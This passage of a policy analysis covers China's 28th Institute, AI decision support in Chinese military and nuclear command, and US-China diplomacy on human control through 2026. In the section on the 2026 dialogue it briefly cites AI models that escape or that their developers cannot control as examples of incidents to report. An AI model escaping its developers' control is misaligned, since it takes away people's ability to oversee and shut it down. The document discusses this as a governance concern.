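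No known public evidence shows that the 28th Institute has a role in Chinese nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2024 study of Chinese NC3 lists the 28th Institute in a table, but the entry relies on a passage about 4G mobile networks on Chinese island outposts in *South China Sea Military Capabilities Series* (Dahm, 2020). That passage mentions in passing that the 28th Institute makes command information systems for the PLA.

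One Chinese analysis, translated by Su and Yuan, lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: using it to analyse intelligence and support decisions, to improve command and control systems, or to make launchers more autonomous. It predicts that AI would identify a nuclear attack faster and more accurately, and forecast where an enemy might deploy its weapons. The analysis describes what the technology could do and does not announce a Chinese programme. Su and Yuan find that Chinese writers know the Western arguments about risk well, and two PLA analysts in their collection build on an article by Johnson. China's official papers say that humans must always control AI weapons.

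Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the risk lies in how military organizations use AI. Public debate tends to start with an algorithm that launches a missile by itself, which the centre points out governments have found easy to disavow. China is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it affirmed this with the United States in 2024. But the person who controls the launch can still depend on software for all their information about the attack.

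This matters particularly for China, which has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and so needs to recognize whether an incoming attack is nuclear. If a program mistakes a conventional missile for a nuclear one, a leader may order nuclear retaliation believing he is keeping that promise. The same reasoning supports better warning systems, because a leader who can reliably tell the two apart has less reason to assume a missile is nuclear.

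Conventional and nuclear forces may also share sensors, networks or command posts. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might bomb a command post to stop conventional missile attacks. If the post also serves nuclear units, Chinese leaders could mistake the strike for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. A decision-support program might make that mistake more likely if it reported the loss of nuclear communications but not the reason for the American strike, or less likely if it showed that other nuclear communication links still worked. This is the most plausible way for a 28th Institute product to affect a nuclear crisis, since a system sold for conventional command could carry information that nuclear commanders use. It is not publicly known whether any of the institute's systems does so.

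## What have Washington and Beijing done about AI in military command?

Washington has restricted exports to the 28th Institute, and both governments have affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of the published terms limits the software that a conventional headquarters uses to identify targets or choose between options, which is the kind the institute makes.

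### The export listing

The US Commerce Department added the institute to its Entity List in December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) lists it as "China Electronics Technology Group Corporation No. 28 Institute", with eight aliases. Anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rule also applies to some products made in other countries with American technology, so a foreign chip factory may need a licence too.

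The bureau's stated reason was that the institute had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernization. It gave the same reason for 21 organizations and described the group as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. That description fits the ten organizations named after Cambricon, a Chinese chip company, better than it fits a developer of command systems. The group also includes Nanjing LES and the information systems laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology. The rule shows that US officials believed the institute was buying American technology for military purposes, but it does not establish that the institute has ever made a chip. The bureau did not disclose which items it meant, and it did not mention command software in its explanation.

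The listing can make it slower and more expensive for the institute to obtain advanced processors and engineering tools. It affects the command software less, because engineers in Nanjing write it themselves and can copy a finished program at almost no cost. They can also build on Chinese language models such as DeepSeek's. The listing also hinders civilian work, such as Nanjing LES's air traffic software.

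An export rule cannot determine how much a commander relies on the software he already has. If the listing works, the PLA may end up with a program that makes more mistakes. That would make a crisis safer if officers noticed the mistakes and relied on the program less, but more dangerous if they did not. The listing would also be awkward to give up in negotiations, because the committee of US departments that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

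### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

Diplomats have dealt more directly with the question of who decides, though mostly for nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 position paper in which China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation from military AI. That year China also called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems", according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The word "relevant" lets each government decide which systems count, and a program that sorts radar tracks is arguably not a weapon system.

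American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no joint commitments. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) points out that this statement echoes a document that France, Britain and the United States had earlier submitted at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington had therefore already accepted the principle, and only Beijing's agreement was new.

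Biden and Xi's statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a small part of nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A program could interpret the warning data and rank the possible responses, and a president who picked the top-ranked one would still have made the decision. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command.

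Biden and Xi did not define "human control." The term could be read broadly, to also imply minimum standards for warning systems and for the time a leader has to think, but either government could adopt the narrow reading and truthfully say it had kept its word. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states interpret human control very differently in the older debate about autonomous weapons, and that it matters how each nuclear power defines the steps leading up to a decision.

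However the Lima statement is read, it does not cover the coastal missile battery if its missiles are conventional. The PLA could let software fire the battery at an unidentified aircraft without breaking the commitment. The United States could likewise let software choose a conventional missile's target, even a command post that also serves China's nuclear forces. The statement does not cover anything the 28th Institute is publicly known to sell.

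The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear retaliation by itself, but the two leaders gave up little by promising this. They would find it harder to give up decision support. Yuan's (2026) brief on Chinese views of AI and nuclear weapons includes the argument that generative AI is a core technology for producing decision-support information and following a fast-changing battle.

### The dialogue of 2026

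At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing has as much reason to withhold that information as Washington has to attend and seek it.

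The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Finance and trade officials meet often and have working relationships, which helps, but an agreement about command software would need the consent of military commanders.

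Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. Their governments then published separate accounts, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the warning channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

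"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two governments probably mean the same thing. However, most specialists use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to that would not help an officer whose ordinary radar software had mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

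China's readout of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the Lima statement because it is not confined to nuclear weapons, but vaguer because it does not identify who must control what. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi talked of keeping the *development* of AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A government can do that by ensuring that developers can shut down a dangerous model, without requiring an officer to approve each missile launch.

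The topics proposed for November were closer to the first idea. 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-media commentary account, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and described three likely directions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: the two sides could agree on how to classify risks, settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. Its examples were models that escape or that their developers can't control. Bessent gave a similar list in a speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He presented the channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of the speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*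 (2026), adds that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Neither 玉渊谭天's list nor Bessent's includes military command.

The channel could still matter to military commanders if the governments define "incident" broadly enough. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents affecting national security, which would presumably include a missile fired because of a software error. A week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

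It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to a column by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The column is about what developers should have to do before they release a system, which is again a civilian question.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on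 "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a stronger outcome, but a financial news site is weak evidence for such a large claim, and neither government is known to have published any such guardrails.

The two governments did not name the 28th Institute or any other supplier in the passages on AI they published after their meetings. The institute does appear on export-control lists, which a government issues unilaterally.

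### Building confidence without inspections

Lonergan classes the 2026 agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to war. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several such measures during the Cold War. She argues that the agreement should not be judged as arms control. It does not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

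This standard is sensible, and even a modest channel could meet it. If a Chinese battery shot down an American patrol plane because a program had labelled it hostile, a call within minutes, before American commanders had chosen a response, could prevent a second shot. The call would require no treaty and reveal few secrets.

But a government that had fired on purpose would say the same thing. American officials would want evidence, such as the program's logs, but sharing them would reveal how the system works, and a technician could alter them. They would learn more from what China did next. If it switched off the battery's radar and moved its ships back, it would accept a military disadvantage, which a country planning another attack would be reluctant to do. The channel would therefore work best if the two sides agreed beforehand which visible steps should follow a warning.

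A telephone line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and a new line would not have changed that decision.

Unofficial talks have tried to deal with an earlier problem, that the two sides use the same words differently. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. Members of both delegations contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) again pairs an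 American with a Chinese author, and considers which uses of AI in national security the two countries might accept. Experts can explore ideas that officials cannot yet endorse, but they cannot commit either military, and a shared definition of "human control" would have little effect unless commanders wrote it into their procedures.

SIPRI's 2025 paper makes a more concrete suggestion, that nuclear-armed states identify the specific attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing. The two countries might agree, for instance, that no warning program should raise the alert level of nuclear forces automatically, or that an officer's silence should never count as consent to fire. An officer can tell whether his own unit follows a rule like that, but not whether it follows a general promise to keep AI under human control. The other country would still have to rely on his government's assurance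 that the rule was being followed.

### Why software is hard to verify

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Each could verify the other's compliance because satellites detect the heat of a large rocket. Satellites could not verify an agreement on AI in military command in the same way, because they cannot show whether a server in a command post recommends targets or stores personnel files.

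Inspectors inside the building would face much the same problem. They might find a program that waits for an officer's approval before firing, but after they left, a technician could change one setting so that it fired unless the officer objected within thirty seconds. Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program, to confirm that the version they saw in June was identical to the one they saw in March. The fingerprint would not show which version the unit would run in a war, or whether the unit had another copy elsewhere.

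AI makes inspection harder still. In principle, inspectors can read an ordinary program's code and work out what it will do. With a large language model, they mostly have to rely on testing, and in the war-game studies the same model often gave different advice when researchers repeated a question. Testing also reveals secrets. An inspector who finds out which flight patterns a program misclassifies as an airliner's has learned how to hide a bomber, so the tests that would most reassure one side are also the most dangerous for the other to allow.

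Export officials do carry out a simpler check. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced the December listings, it also took 25 Chinese companies off its restricted lists and credited host governments for helping it confirm that companies were genuine. That shows Beijing will sometimes accept a check when its companies benefit. But confirming that a buyer is genuine is far easier than finding out how a headquarters uses its software in a crisis, and the PLA would gain much less from letting Americans look.

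Each government also has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Americans can point to the PLA's secrecy and to its writers' willingness to treat human control as a practical question. The Chinese can point to Trump's remark, quoted by Lonergan, that "whoever wins AI wins", and to the chip restrictions that BigGo Finance says Washington tightened shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders met there. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect that Americans are asking about safety partly to find out what China has built.

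A promise needs less checking when the country making it would want to keep it anyway. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, which gives outsiders some reason to believe that it will not let a machine launch nuclear weapons. They have no such reason to expect restraint in the use of AI for decision support, which could strengthen the Party's control.
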